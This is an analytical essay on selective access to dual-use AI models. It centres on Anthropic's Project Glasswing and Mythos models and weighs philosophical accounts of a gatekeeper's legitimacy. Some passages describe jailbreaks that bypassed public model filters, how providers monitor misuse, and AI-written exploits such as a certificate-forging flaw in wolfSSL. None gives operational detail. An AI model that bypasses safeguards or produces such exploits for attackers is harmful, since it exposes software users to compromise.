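# Selective Access to Dangerous AI Capabilities: Legitimacy, Discretion and Accountability

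## How selective access to AI models works

Selective access means giving an AI model, or a less restricted version of it, only to chosen recipients. On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced such an arrangement for Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model. Anthropic judged that the model showed AI could surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), named eleven partners, including Microsoft, Apple, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentioned more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. These roughly 50 organisations could use the model to search their systems for flaws and repair them. Anthropic did not plan to make the model generally available.

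Anthropic was the gatekeeper here, the company or public body that decides who gets selective access, and the organisations it admitted were the recipients. The recipients gained lead time, a period in which they could use the capability before others obtained it by any route. Whether a small group may rightly hand out such an advantage, and to whom it should answer, depends a good deal on what the group decides and how much of the decision it can later reverse.

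Mythos Preview was restricted because its ability to find software flaws is dual-use, meaning that it serves both protection and attack. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and used in many firewalls. Anyone who knew of the flaw could crash a machine remotely just by connecting to it. The search for such a flaw is the same whether a maintainer wants to patch it or an attacker wants to use it in an attack first. Even an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw, has a defensive use, because a defender may need one to check that a patch works. Anthropic told OpenBSD's maintainers about the flaw, and they fixed it.

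A filter that reads only the wording of a request has little evidence of the user's intent. In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) gives the example of a user who asks which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. The user might be a vaccine researcher, or might want to alter a virus so that it escapes the immune system. Refusing would fail the researcher, but answering may help someone with harmful aims, who can also split one plainly harmful question into a series of innocent-looking ones. Wybitul proposes verifying who is asking, which is also the idea behind selective access.

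### The range of release choices

A developer that keeps a model in-house controls nearly everything about its use. OpenAI did this temporarily in August 2026, when it delayed its model Astra after the model reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests, as Axios reported in *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). The developer still has to guard against theft of the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because anyone who has them can run a copy. It also can't stop rivals from building something similar, and outside defenders can't use the model while it is held back.

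Under selective access, the model normally stays on servers run by the developer or a cloud company, and recipients send it requests over the internet. The gatekeeper still decides who may log in and for which tasks, can usually see what recipients ask for, and can close an account. But it cannot recall what the model has already produced, such as a working exploit, which a recipient can copy like any other file.

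Anthropic added a narrower form of access in August 2026. Some security products now run Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, in the background. Their customers cannot send the model their own requests and receive only finished results, such as a suggested patch or an alert. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user can steer the model directly, so a product that provides only results can reach many more people.

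When a developer releases a model publicly behind filters, it gives up most of its choice about who uses the model but keeps control over what the model will do for them. Anthropic released Fable 5, a public sibling of Mythos 5, on these terms on 9 June 2026. Its safeguards block some high-risk requests about hacking and biology and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. An Anthropic manager conceded in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) that some legitimate security work would be diverted too. Filters also miss some dangerous requests. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it suspects that no developer can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round safeguards, and that it expects someone will eventually find one that works broadly. The developer can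 still watch for such tricks, tighten the filters and, if necessary, switch the model off.

Open weights are the least restrictive form of access. The developer publishes the model's parameters for anyone to download, and afterward it cannot observe how the model is used or withdraw access. Users can retrain their copies to remove safeguards. Almost all of the developer's influence comes from what it did before release, such as keeping dangerous material out of the training data. Researchers disagree about whether current methods for deleting knowledge from a trained model actually delete it.

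### Six decisions in a scheme

Before anyone applies for access, the gatekeeper must decide how capable a model has to be to warrant restriction. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google's AI lab, Google DeepMind, describes one method. It defines a capability threshold as a level at which access to the model would significantly enhance someone's ability to cause severe harm, compared with existing tools. Developers cannot cause severe harm to test a model, so they use stand-in tasks: multiple-choice questions, practical assignments, written answers that experts score, and trials that measure how far a person gets with the model's help. Because they cannot test continuously, they set a warning level some way below the threshold.

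The scheme requires a good deal of judgement before anyone applies for access. Test results depend heavily on how hard the testers try. DeepMind's account cites researchers who raised performance on one hacking benchmark by up to 20 times, partly by giving the model tools and letting it reason step by step. The wording of the threshold is also open to interpretation. If the threshold is that a model "meaningfully" helps an amateur to build a biological weapon, somebody has to decide how much help that is and which weapons count.

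The next step is to choose the recipients. This involves an access review, which examines an application for selective access or a decision to refuse or withdraw it. DeepMind divides the review into two policies. The use-case policy determines which purposes justify access to the dual-use capability, based on an analysis of threats, costs and benefits. Applicants submit a statement of intended use, much as researchers at many universities submit plans for dual-use experiments to a review body. The user policy covers applicants' identity and trustworthiness, and DeepMind bases it largely on banking practice. The reviewer may ask for government-issued identification, check lists of known terrorists, search press reports and examine the applicant's past queries to the model. For riskier customers, banks also identify the people who ultimately own a company, in case someone is hiding behind it.

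An applicant can pass one check and fail the other. A reputable security firm could satisfy the user policy but propose a project outside the approved purposes, while a criminal could propose an acceptable project but fail on identity. Both checks aim to keep out people who might do harm, but they don't provide a way to choose between two honest applicants when the gatekeeper wants to admit only one. DeepMind's discussion of access restrictions also describes no way for a refused applicant to contest the decision.

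For two months after the April announcement, organisations lobbied Anthropic behind the scenes for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios. On 2 June Anthropic admitted 150 more organisations, including operators in power, water and healthcare, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Executive Order 14409, as published in the Federal Register, has since provided for a voluntary framework in which developers and US officials select "trusted partners" together.

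The gatekeeper sets conditions on the tasks a recipient may perform, the people who may log in and the security of their accounts, and it can build some of these conditions into the model's behaviour. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows this with a flaw that was already public. The standard GPT-5.5 declined to write a working exploit for the flaw, but the version for verified defenders wrote one. That version then declined to try the exploit on a live website, while GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI reserved for a smaller group, did so. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less and did not intend it to be significantly more capable than GPT-5.5, so its recipients mostly gained permission to do more with similar capabilities.

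Monitoring lets the gatekeeper check whether recipients keep their promises. Some of the warning signs in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* are borrowed from finance, including connections from sanctioned countries, a sudden jump in volume and a change in who owns the account. Others come from the content of conversations. A small, cheap classifier can screen everything and pass doubtful cases to a larger model or a human reviewer. If something looks wrong, the system can end the session, steer the model towards refusing or quietly switch the user to a weaker model. Monitoring reduces users' privacy, because the gatekeeper must keep records of what they ask. Anthropic required customer data for Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days and acknowledged that the change was a real drawback with customers.

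The gatekeeper can also withdraw access, most obviously for misuse. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a policy paper on advanced AI, proposed revoking access for users who try to break a model's safeguards. The largest withdrawal of 2026, however, began on 12 June, when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic. To comply, the company disabled both models for every customer. Anthropic understood the order to be a response to a way of bypassing Fable 5's filters, which would mean that the recipients of Mythos 5 lost access through no misconduct of their own.

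The order also affected users unevenly. A week later, Dragos and Cisco still had access to the older Mythos Preview, but ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had lost its access, according to Constantin's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (2026). On 26 June, the government let more than 100 companies and institutions use Mythos 5, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026). Four days later, Anthropic announced that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls entirely, in a post reproduced by Willison (2026).

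The last decision is when to end the restriction. In April Anthropic made wider release of models like Mythos conditional on safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. Nine weeks later it judged the safeguards good enough for Fable 5, though Mythos 5 remained limited to chosen recipients. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) contrasted this quick change with the company's earlier view that no existing safeguards sufficed. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 partners on 26 June, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026). OpenAI promised general availability "in the coming weeks" and said that government access processes of this kind should not become the long-term default. Neither company committed to a date at the outset, so the gatekeepers controlled the length of the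 lead time.

### From structured access to selective access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) starts from the observation that an AI model is both a file that people can copy and a tool that they can use. Developers cannot take back a file they have shared, but if they keep it and only let people use the model, they can set rules, watch for violations and change their minds. Shevlane compares this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. Structured access needs two sorts of control: use controls, which govern who may use the system and for what, and controls on modification and reproduction, which stop users from building a copy without use controls. An early example was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI let approved users reach only through an online interface.

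Shevlane also addressed the objection that such a scheme concentrates power in developers, who may have a commercial interest in the outcome and owe nobody an explanation. Shevlane replied that giving everyone a copy lets each person use the technology as they like, but gives nobody a say in how others use it and may well strengthen those who are already powerful. This is a fair point against open release. Shevlane also argued that developers need not decide alone, because governments could set the standards, or a central body could host many developers' models and decide who can use each one. Here Shevlane concedes much of the objection, because the remedy depends on institutions that the paper could describe only as possibilities.

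By 2025 the discussion had moved to particular users and dangers. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggested that virologists with a legitimate need could get dual-use capabilities after verification, much as laboratories must justify their orders of hazardous material. In cybersecurity, developers had mostly asked how attackers might misuse a model. A proposal for "differential access" argued that they should also ask which defenders could use it safely and do the most good with it, and then actively help those defenders adopt it. Developers would promote low-risk capabilities widely, manage access to riskier ones in tiers, and restrict the most dangerous to a few selected defenders. Defenders would be chosen by how securely they can handle the tool and how much others depend on them, which favours large software suppliers. The proposal acknowledges that a strict scheme can leave hospitals,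 schools and water utilities further behind, although they are often easy targets with little money for security.

Project Glasswing in its first weeks looked much like the strictest of these settings, and the later programmes look like the middle one. By June 2026, Axios was describing selective access as the strategy the leading laboratories were converging on. In October, Anthropic replaced its single level of verified access with three, which security teams apply for (*Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Selective access has developed faster than the institutions around it. Anthropic wrote in April that an independent body might be the ideal home for this kind of work in the medium term, but the companies began by deciding for themselves who would get access.

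### The four parties

The gatekeeper takes the blame if a recipient misuses the model, but it also has a commercial interest in selling access. Axios noted that selective access lets Anthropic and OpenAI keep dangerous abilities away from attackers while earning money from them. Recipients gain lead time, but their work is monitored and they become targets for anyone who wants to steal their logins. Refused applicants go without the model's protection, and may lose business if a competing security firm can find flaws that they cannot.

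The fourth party is everyone who never applied for access. This is the largest group and the least involved in the process, and most people in it will not know that anyone made a decision. The decision can still affect them. For example, a hospital patient is safer if a recipient finds a flaw in the hospital's software and the hospital installs the patch, but worse off if a recipient's access leaks or if the hospital's supplier was not given access.

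### Main events of 2026

- **7 April:** Anthropic announces Project Glasswing and gives Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations.
- **7 May:** OpenAI opens a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber to defenders of critical infrastructure.
- **2 June:** Anthropic admits 150 more organisations; Executive Order 14409 appears the same day.
- **9 June:** Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public with filters and keeps Mythos 5 for chosen recipients.
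- **12 June:** Anthropic disables both models for all customers after a US government directive.
- **26 June:** The US government allows Mythos 5 for some "trusted partners"; OpenAI previews GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20.
- **30 June:** Anthropic announces the end of the export controls and restores access from the next day.
- **10 August:** Axios reports that OpenAI is giving vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, days after the company delayed Astra.
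- **21 August:** Anthropic begins to offer Mythos 5's results through security products, without direct access to the model.
- **6 October:** Anthropic opens its three-tier Cyber Verification Program.

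## What makes a gatekeeper legitimate

An organisation that asked for Mythos Preview in May 2026 and did not get it had to live with the result, even if it thought Anthropic had chosen badly. It might also have asked why the choice was Anthropic's to make, which is a question about legitimacy. Legitimacy is the standing to make a decision that others have reason to accept even when they disagree with it. A tennis player who thinks the umpire misjudged a ball still has a reason to play on, because both players agreed to let the umpire decide when they entered the match. Participants in the market for security software never agreed that an AI company would decide who gets the best tools first.

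### Legality, approval and good results

*Justification and Legitimacy* (Simmons, 1999) separates two questions about states that are often confused. To justify the state is to show that having one is morally acceptable and better than having none. A state's legitimacy is its right to impose duties on particular people, to have them comply, and to use force if they do not. Following John Locke, Simmons holds that this right can come only from a state's actual dealings with a person, chiefly that person's free consent. He compares the state to a business, which has no right to enrol people as clients and bill them just because it is efficient, generous and useful.

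A good case for restricting a model likewise does not establish the standing of the company that restricts it. A convincing argument that somebody should keep Mythos Preview from the general public does not settle whether Anthropic should choose who gets access. Simmons also treats legitimacy as a relation with each person separately, so a gatekeeper can be legitimate towards some people but not others. The recipients of Mythos Preview accepted Anthropic's conditions. A refused applicant asked for access but never agreed to abide by the answer, and a hospital patient whose records depend on the outcome agreed to nothing.

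In Simmons's reconstruction, Immanuel Kant argued that nobody's rights are secure outside a society under law, so everyone has a duty to join one and obey it. A version for AI would be that nobody's computers are safe if anyone can use a dangerous model, so everyone has a duty to accept control over such models. Simmons answers that a duty to enter some civil society does not explain why people must obey the particular state they live in. Likewise, a duty to accept some control over dangerous models does not establish a duty to accept control by Anthropic or the US government.

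Acting lawfully is not enough to make a gatekeeper legitimate. For Simmons, governing by the accepted rules is a merit in a regime, but it does not obviously give the regime a right over anyone. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, add that states cannot confer legitimacy through legal consent if they have none themselves, as when a tyranny signs a treaty. The more pressing problem for an AI gatekeeper is that legislators wrote most of the rules that bear on a software company's choice of customers, such as competition and discrimination law, before any model could find flaws on this scale. Complying with all of them therefore shows little about whether a company should hold this power.

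Many social scientists, following Max Weber, call a government legitimate when its subjects believe that it is. Buchanan and Keohane distinguish this sociological sense from the normative one, in which a legitimate institution has the right to rule. Disputes about whether the World Trade Organization is legitimate are usually about the normative sense. Simmons adds that if belief were enough, a state could make itself legitimate by indoctrination. A gatekeeper would not need indoctrination to be thought legitimate, since most of the public never hears whom it refused. Approval still matters in practice, because an access scheme works badly if hospitals, rival companies and foreign governments see no reason to cooperate with it.

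Making good decisions does not give a gatekeeper the right to make them. Simmons notes that doing people favours they never asked for does not give someone a right to direct them. If Anthropic's partners fix flaws in software that a refused applicant uses every day, the applicant has reason to be grateful, but it does not have to accept the list of partners as final.

A gatekeeper exercises power differently from a state. It rarely gives orders, and a refused applicant has nothing to obey. *Automatic Authorities* (Lazar 2024), a study of the power that companies and governments exercise through computer systems, describes how such power often works by removing an option instead of punishing people who choose it. A gatekeeper therefore does not need the full right in Simmons's account, which includes duties of obedience and the use of force. Buchanan and Keohane use a weaker notion that fits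 better, in which people have a reason to comply with a legitimate institution's decisions, or at least not to obstruct them, whether or not they think each decision is good. For a refused applicant, that would mean not borrowing the login of someone who has access or looking for a way round the filters.

### Four accounts of where the right comes from

If legitimacy required consent in Locke's strict sense, every gatekeeper would lack legitimacy towards most of the people it affects, and so would most governments. Other philosophers have looked for a basis for legitimacy that a working institution could have.

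The legal philosopher Joseph Raz based an authority's legitimacy on the help it gives the people it directs. Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, summarises Raz's "normal justification thesis": the normal way to justify a person's authority over others is to show that they would comply better with reasons that already apply to them if they treated that person's directives as authoritative. A captain who wants to keep a ship off the rocks does better to follow a harbour pilot than to guess at the channel. The pilot's instruction then replaces the captain's own weighing of the reasons, whereas advice would only add to it. Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, concedes that this "service conception" may appear too thin, and defends a modified version with an independence condition, which requires that getting the right answer on the matter be more important than deciding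 for oneself.

On Raz's account, a gatekeeper has authority over applicants only on questions it can judge better than they can. A water utility, for example, already has reasons to protect its own systems and to keep working exploits away from criminals. It cannot investigate the other applicants for a model, but a gatekeeper can check their identities and monitor their requests, so the utility has reason to defer to the gatekeeper on that point. An AI developer might also have this kind of authority about which capabilities are dangerous. The account gives much less support to a developer's choice between a power company and a hospital that are equally honest, because the developer has no special knowledge of which one needs the model sooner.

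Darwall objects that Raz's thesis supplies reasons of the wrong kind. A client who would do better by following a financial adviser has a reason to listen, but that does not give the adviser a right to demand it. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, argues that if authority depends on the soundness of decisions, it is hard to explain why a democratic decision should bind people apart from its results. People who lose an election generally accept the outcome, even though they still think the winners are wrong, partly because they had the same say as everyone else.

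On a democratic account, the right to decide comes from the people who must live with the decisions, through a procedure that treats them as equals. Lazar argues that the more an institution pervades people's lives, the more important it is that the authority to run it comes from them. His example is contact tracing during the COVID-19 pandemic. Phone apps seemed likely to work best if they fed into the work of human contact tracers, but this could have reduced privacy by creating a central database of people's close contacts. Google and Apple, whose software the apps depended on, adopted a decentralised design that ruled out such a database. Lazar objects that the decision belonged to the public health authorities of democracies, whether or not the two companies weighed privacy and public health correctly.

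Anthropic made a comparable trade-off when it restricted Mythos Preview, and it had no mandate from any electorate. Such a decision is more legitimate when an elected government takes it over or shares in it, since voters can eventually remove the people in charge. Buchanan and Keohane caution against relying too heavily on this. There can be so many steps between voters and an official with wide discretion that the popular will has only a nominal effect. A democratic government also answers to its own citizens and tends to disregard foreigners' interests. The US directive of June 2026, for instance, cut off foreign nationals, who cannot vote in American elections.

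Philip Pettit's account concerns who controls power once someone has it. In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit argues that people are unfree if someone else can interfere in their lives at will, even if the interference never comes. The usual illustration is a slave with a kind master. The master may never give a harsh order, but the slave still depends on the master's good mood and must take care to preserve it. On this view, power no longer dominates people once they can control it through means such as elections, courts and rules that the powerful cannot change alone.

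Applicants with no rule to cite and nobody to appeal to can only lobby, as organisations did for Mythos Preview. They have good reason to stay on friendly terms with the gatekeeper and to think twice before criticising it in public. Recipients have the same reason if the gatekeeper can end their access whenever it likes. Pettit would object to this dependence even if the gatekeeper had never punished a critic.

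Buchanan and Keohane wrote about bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the International Monetary Fund, which affect people everywhere although the world has no electorate to authorise them. They presume that such a body is illegitimate unless democratic states continue to consent to it, but they do not require the body itself to be democratic. They also set three criteria. Minimal moral acceptability means that the institution does not persist in serious injustices, above all violations of the least controversial human rights. Comparative benefit means that it provides what it was created to provide, and that no feasible alternative would do significantly better. Institutional integrity means that there is no glaring gap between what it professes and what it does. The United Nations' Oil-for-Food programme for Iraq had such a gap. More than half of the participating companies paid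 illegal surcharges or kickbacks, and the UN bodies responsible for oversight did not follow their own procedures.

Outsiders often cannot tell whether an institution meets these criteria, and they disagree about what justice requires of it. Buchanan and Keohane therefore also require the institution to be open to challenge. It must publicly justify its more controversial policies, release the information critics need, and let them contest even how it is held accountable. Persistently withholding such information is enough to create a presumption that the institution is illegitimate. They compare this to a used car sale, in which the buyer may fairly suspect the worst if the seller won't let a mechanic inspect the car.

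No states created Anthropic, and it issues no rules to governments, so the standard applies to it only by analogy. The analogy is reasonable because the standard addresses power over people who share no electorate. In a later lecture on areas where states are weak, Keohane adapted the standard to situations that lack both strong government and genuine democratic publics. Project Glasswing would probably meet the requirement of minimal moral acceptability. Comparative benefit is harder to judge because it depends on whether filters could have made a wider release safe, which is a fair question given the early release of Fable 5. If a programme promises to protect critical software, integrity would require it to admit the people who maintain that software, including those who bring in no revenue. Openness is the most awkward requirement, because a gatekeeper cannot publish unpatched flaws or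 explain exactly how it detects misuse. It can still publish its criteria, the number of applicants it refused and its general reasons.

### A gatekeeper that is always right

Suppose a gatekeeper never makes a mistake. It admits every organisation whose access would do more good than harm, in the best order, and keeps out everyone who would misuse the model. It ends each restriction on the right day. But it gives no reasons and hears no appeals, and nobody can replace it. The most common complaint about gatekeepers, that they choose badly, does not apply here, so the only remaining question is whether this one has the right to decide.

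Raz's account comes closest to justifying this gatekeeper. A utility that has reason to want fewer successful attacks would do more to prevent them by accepting a refusal than by trying to get round it. The independence condition might protect a choice such as whom to marry, but it hardly covers access to a model that writes exploits. However, people would need some way to know that the gatekeeper is always right. *Authority and Expertise* makes a related argument against rule by experts. An expert's authority has to make up for shortcomings in people's own judgement, and it cannot do this if following the expert is no easier than acting on the reasons directly. In a society with many outlooks, people may also have reason to follow different experts. If a gatekeeper explains nothing, applicants can judge it only by its results, many of which must stay secret for a while. So even on Raz's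 account, the gatekeeper would have to be somewhat open before most people had reason to defer to it.

In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund grants that some people know better than others what should be done, but denies that this gives them authority. He calls the inference the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" In a 2006 *Cato Unbound* debate about giving economists or college graduates more political power, he argued that some reasonable citizens could doubt these groups' claim to know best, and that this was enough to make it wrong to expect everyone to accept their rule on that ground.

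The economist Bryan Caplan, debating Estlund, pointed out that a majority bosses people around just as much as a panel of experts would. Estlund agreed in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), and said that bosses can be legitimate, but that knowing best does not make a boss legitimate. Caplan answered in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that really knowing best seems a much better credential than being more numerous. He also suspected that Estlund's test, which asks whether a claim to expertise is generally acceptable, came close to a circular defence of democracy.

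Caplan's answer has some force here, because the thought experiment stipulates that the gatekeeper knows best. If everyone could verify this, reasonable people would have little reason to doubt it, and Estlund's objection would lose much of its basis. No actual gatekeeper is in that position, because each relies on test results that vary with the testers' effort and on predictions of what applicants will do, and reasonable people can dispute both. Some choices, such as whether to protect a hospital's patients before a bank's customers, also have no answer that everyone would recognise as correct, because they are partly about values. A democratic account leaves such choices to the people affected or their representatives.

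Pettit would reject the gatekeeper even if everyone knew it to be infallible, because its good record depends on its own will and nobody could stop it if that will changed. Lazar notes that Twitter's new leadership in 2022 showed how easily a platform's intentions can change with its ownership. A gatekeeper stipulated never to change would bear little resemblance to any that might exist, since companies get new owners and governments lose elections.

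Buchanan and Keohane's standard gives a more mixed result. The gatekeeper would do extremely well on comparative benefit, but its silence would still create a presumption of illegitimacy, and outsiders would have no way to learn that the presumption was mistaken. Buchanan and Keohane allow good reasons to outweigh the presumption in favour of transparency. A gatekeeper has some, such as the need to keep flaws secret until someone patches them, but those reasons would not excuse refusing to explain anything to anyone.

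So Raz's account is the only one on which making the right decisions could be nearly enough to make a gatekeeper legitimate. But all gatekeepers make mistakes, which narrows the disagreement between his account and the others. People who defer to a gatekeeper do better if someone can find and correct its errors, so Raz's account also gives them a reason to want explanations and appeals.

### The freedom to choose one's customers

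A company might reply that none of this applies to it. A bakery needs no mandate from the voters to decide whom it supplies, and an AI developer is also a business. The argument has four premises:

1. The developer owns the model.
2. Owners may choose with whom they make contracts, within the law.
3. The developer has no duty to sell to any particular applicant, so a refusal takes away nothing to which the applicant had a right.
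4. Nobody needs special standing to do something that violates no one's rights.

It follows that a company needs no legitimacy to decide who may use its model. Philosophers who worry about power offer some support for this argument. Locke, as Simmons quotes him, allowed any number of people to set up an arrangement among themselves because it leaves everyone else as free as before. Buchanan and Keohane warn against "duty dumping", assigning a duty to an institution merely because it has the means and nobody else is acting. Anthropic's ability to protect a small hospital does not by itself show that it has a duty to do so.

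But Locke allows such agreements only if they leave outsiders as free as before, and a contract to use a dual-use capability can expose outsiders to new danger. If a criminal steals a recipient's login, the victims may be people who have no contract with anyone involved, and the parties to the contract cannot consent for them. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Algorithms and the justification of power* reports Lazar's broader claim that companies whose algorithms set the limits of what people can do are in effect governing, and cannot avoid governing even if they want to.

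Nearly all businesses affect strangers, so the broader claim would go too far if it meant that every business that does so needs a public mandate. Lazar's measures of power help to identify which ones do: how strongly the powerful can affect a person, how much of that person's life they can affect, and how many people are subject to the same power. A bakery in a town with other bakeries scores low on all three. A gatekeeper's power covers a fairly narrow area, mostly software security, but the effects can be severe, and a few companies decide for a very large number of people.

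This reply applies mainly to decisions to admit applicants. Building the model and giving people access to it endanger outsiders, but turning an applicant away adds no such danger. For refusals, a better reply is that the gatekeeper controls something others need to defend themselves. Pettit holds that a pharmacist who refuses without good reason to sell an urgently needed medicine interferes with the customer, even though the pharmacist has only declined a sale. A water utility is in a similar position to that customer if attackers are about to obtain a capability that the utility can get only from the gatekeeper.

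The strength of the comparison depends on how much better the restricted model is than public ones, whether a competitor sells something similar, and how soon attackers will catch up. The comparison was fairly strong for Mythos Preview in April 2026 and weaker for GPT-5.5-Cyber, whose recipients mostly gained permissions rather than new capabilities. The warning about duty dumping is also weaker when developers helped to create the need, as they do when their products make attacks cheaper. The United Nations' principles on business and human rights give companies responsibilities on related grounds. Even so, a developer with limited computing capacity cannot supply everyone, and some applicants who need the model would handle it carelessly. Need therefore supports only a claim to fair consideration, which includes treating like cases alike and telling refused applicants why.

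The reasons a company gives for refusing access also matter. An owner who prefers not to sell does not have to justify that preference, but a company that refuses an applicant for the sake of public safety claims to judge on the public's behalf, which owning the model does not entitle it to do. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* observes that AI companies seek legitimacy by invoking democratic values. It recommends contestability, meaning governance that permits public challenges and responds to them.

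A government that helps choose recipients also cannot appeal to freedom of contract to justify its choices, because its officials do not own the model and they hold their power on behalf of others.

Much of the objection still holds. The developer may keep its model in-house, and because it owns the weights, no outsider can demand a copy. Freedom of contract lets it set prices, technical support and most other commercial terms, and no particular applicant can insist on a sale. But the objection fails where the company decides how much danger strangers must bear, or which organisations go without a defence that it gives to others.

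### Six tests for an access scheme

None of these accounts is generally accepted, but together they suggest six tests for a company or a government. The tests work like what Buchanan and Keohane, borrowing from the philosopher John Rawls, call counting principles. A scheme has a stronger claim to legitimacy the more tests it passes and the more fully it passes them. A gatekeeper that acts in an emergency may pass few of them in the first week and still have a reasonable claim, as long as it makes credible efforts to meet the rest.

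- Authorisation: A body that can claim to speak for the people affected gave the gatekeeper its task and can take the task away. This test comes from the democratic account and from Lazar's demand that the right people exercise power. No electorate includes everyone whom a model affects, so a scheme can pass only in part, and it does better if people abroad also have a voice.
- Necessity: The restriction prevents serious harm that a looser arrangement, such as public release behind filters, would not prevent. On Raz's account a gatekeeper has no authority where people would do as well without it, and Buchanan and Keohane's criterion of comparative benefit calls for the same comparison with the alternatives.
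- Public rules: The gatekeeper announces in advance the grounds on which it admits, refuses and removes recipients, and it cannot change them to suit a single case. Pettit's objection to power exercised at will leads here. So does another paper by Lazar, which MINT Lab's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation* summarises: people must be able to know about governing power and challenge it. Details that would help an attacker can stay secret.
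- Impartial selection: The gatekeeper treats like cases alike and does not favour its customers, investors or political allies. Lazar takes this requirement from the rule of law. Buchanan and Keohane treat favouritism as a failure of integrity, and cite research showing that the IMF relaxed its lending standards in the 1990s for countries with rich and powerful patrons.
- Explanation and appeal: An organisation that loses or fails to gain access learns why, and can take its case to someone who did not make the decision. Buchanan and Keohane's requirement of public justification supports the explanation, and Pettit's requirement of control supports the appeal. An appeal also needs accountability, since it achieves little if the reviewer cannot attach consequences to a bad decision.
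- End date: The restriction lapses on a stated date, or when a stated condition comes about, unless the gatekeeper renews it and gives fresh reasons. On Raz's account authority lasts only as long as it helps, and Buchanan and Keohane want institutions to remain open to revision.

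## The argument for restricting access to a few

Whether a restriction is necessary, and when it should end, depends mainly on facts about software, attackers and time. The argument for restricting a model like Mythos Preview starts from its ability to find and exploit flaws on a large scale, which would do serious harm if anyone could use it. Defenders who get the model early can repair their software before attackers have anything similar. Access can leak from each additional recipient, so the list should be short. And because the technology changes faster than anyone can write rules for it, somebody has to judge who belongs on the list and for how long. If all of this is true, a gatekeeper should, for a while, give the model only to a few chosen defenders.

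### The harm from a public release

There is good evidence that such models are dangerous. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used by billions of devices, and built an exploit that would let an attacker forge the certificates browsers use to recognise genuine websites. A customer could not have told a fake bank site from the real one. In its May update on Project Glasswing, Anthropic also reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's cyber ranges, which are simulated multistep attacks. By October the company had a stronger model in-house. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes five attacks that this model built, including one that runs an attacker's code on a Linux machine without any action by the user.

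Sceptics point out that attackers have never used most of the flaws available to them. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* puts the share they have used at 5 to 6 percent. The security company VulnCheck has tracked 442 entries crediting Anthropic in the public catalogue of software flaws, and knows of only two that attackers have exploited. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But attacks would be rare both if the danger was small and if the restriction worked, so the low number does not show which is true. The historical share is also a poor guide, because turning a flaw into a working exploit used to take experts a lot of time. Just Security argues that Mythos stands out because it can do this by itself, potentially within minutes or hours of finding the flaw.

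So the harm premise is fairly well supported for a release without safeguards, but much less so for a public release behind filters. A gatekeeper has to rule out that alternative before it can call a restriction necessary.

### What defenders did with the lead time

By 22 May, about six weeks after the launch, the roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, a figure that Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) repeated on 2 June. Most partners had found hundreds each. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical, and considered the model's false-alarm rate better than that of human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model.

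Outsiders cannot check the total of 10,000, which covers flaws partners found in their own software, because Anthropic withheld the details to avoid exposing unrepaired flaws. Its figures for open-source software are much better documented. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview on more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model reported 23,019 possible flaws, of which it rated 6,202 high or critical. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, examined 1,752 of the flaws rated high or critical, reproducing each one where they could and reassessing its severity. They found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and 1,094 (62.4%) were high or critical, so the model had overrated more than a third of them.

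Repairs lagged far behind reports. By 22 May, Anthropic had told open-source maintainers about 530 high or critical flaws, and they had patched 75. The company gave three reasons: the usual 90-day period for fixing a flaw had only begun, some maintainers patch without announcing it, and maintainers were already overloaded.

Later figures bear on the first reason. On its disclosure dashboard for 2 November, Anthropic (2026) listed 37,966 candidates from Mythos Preview and other Claude models. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected flaw before anyone has triaged it, so this number measures the models' output more than the danger. Outside firms had examined 6,376 candidates and confirmed 6,009. Maintainers had received 5,087 reports of all severity levels and had released fixes for 629, or about one in eight.

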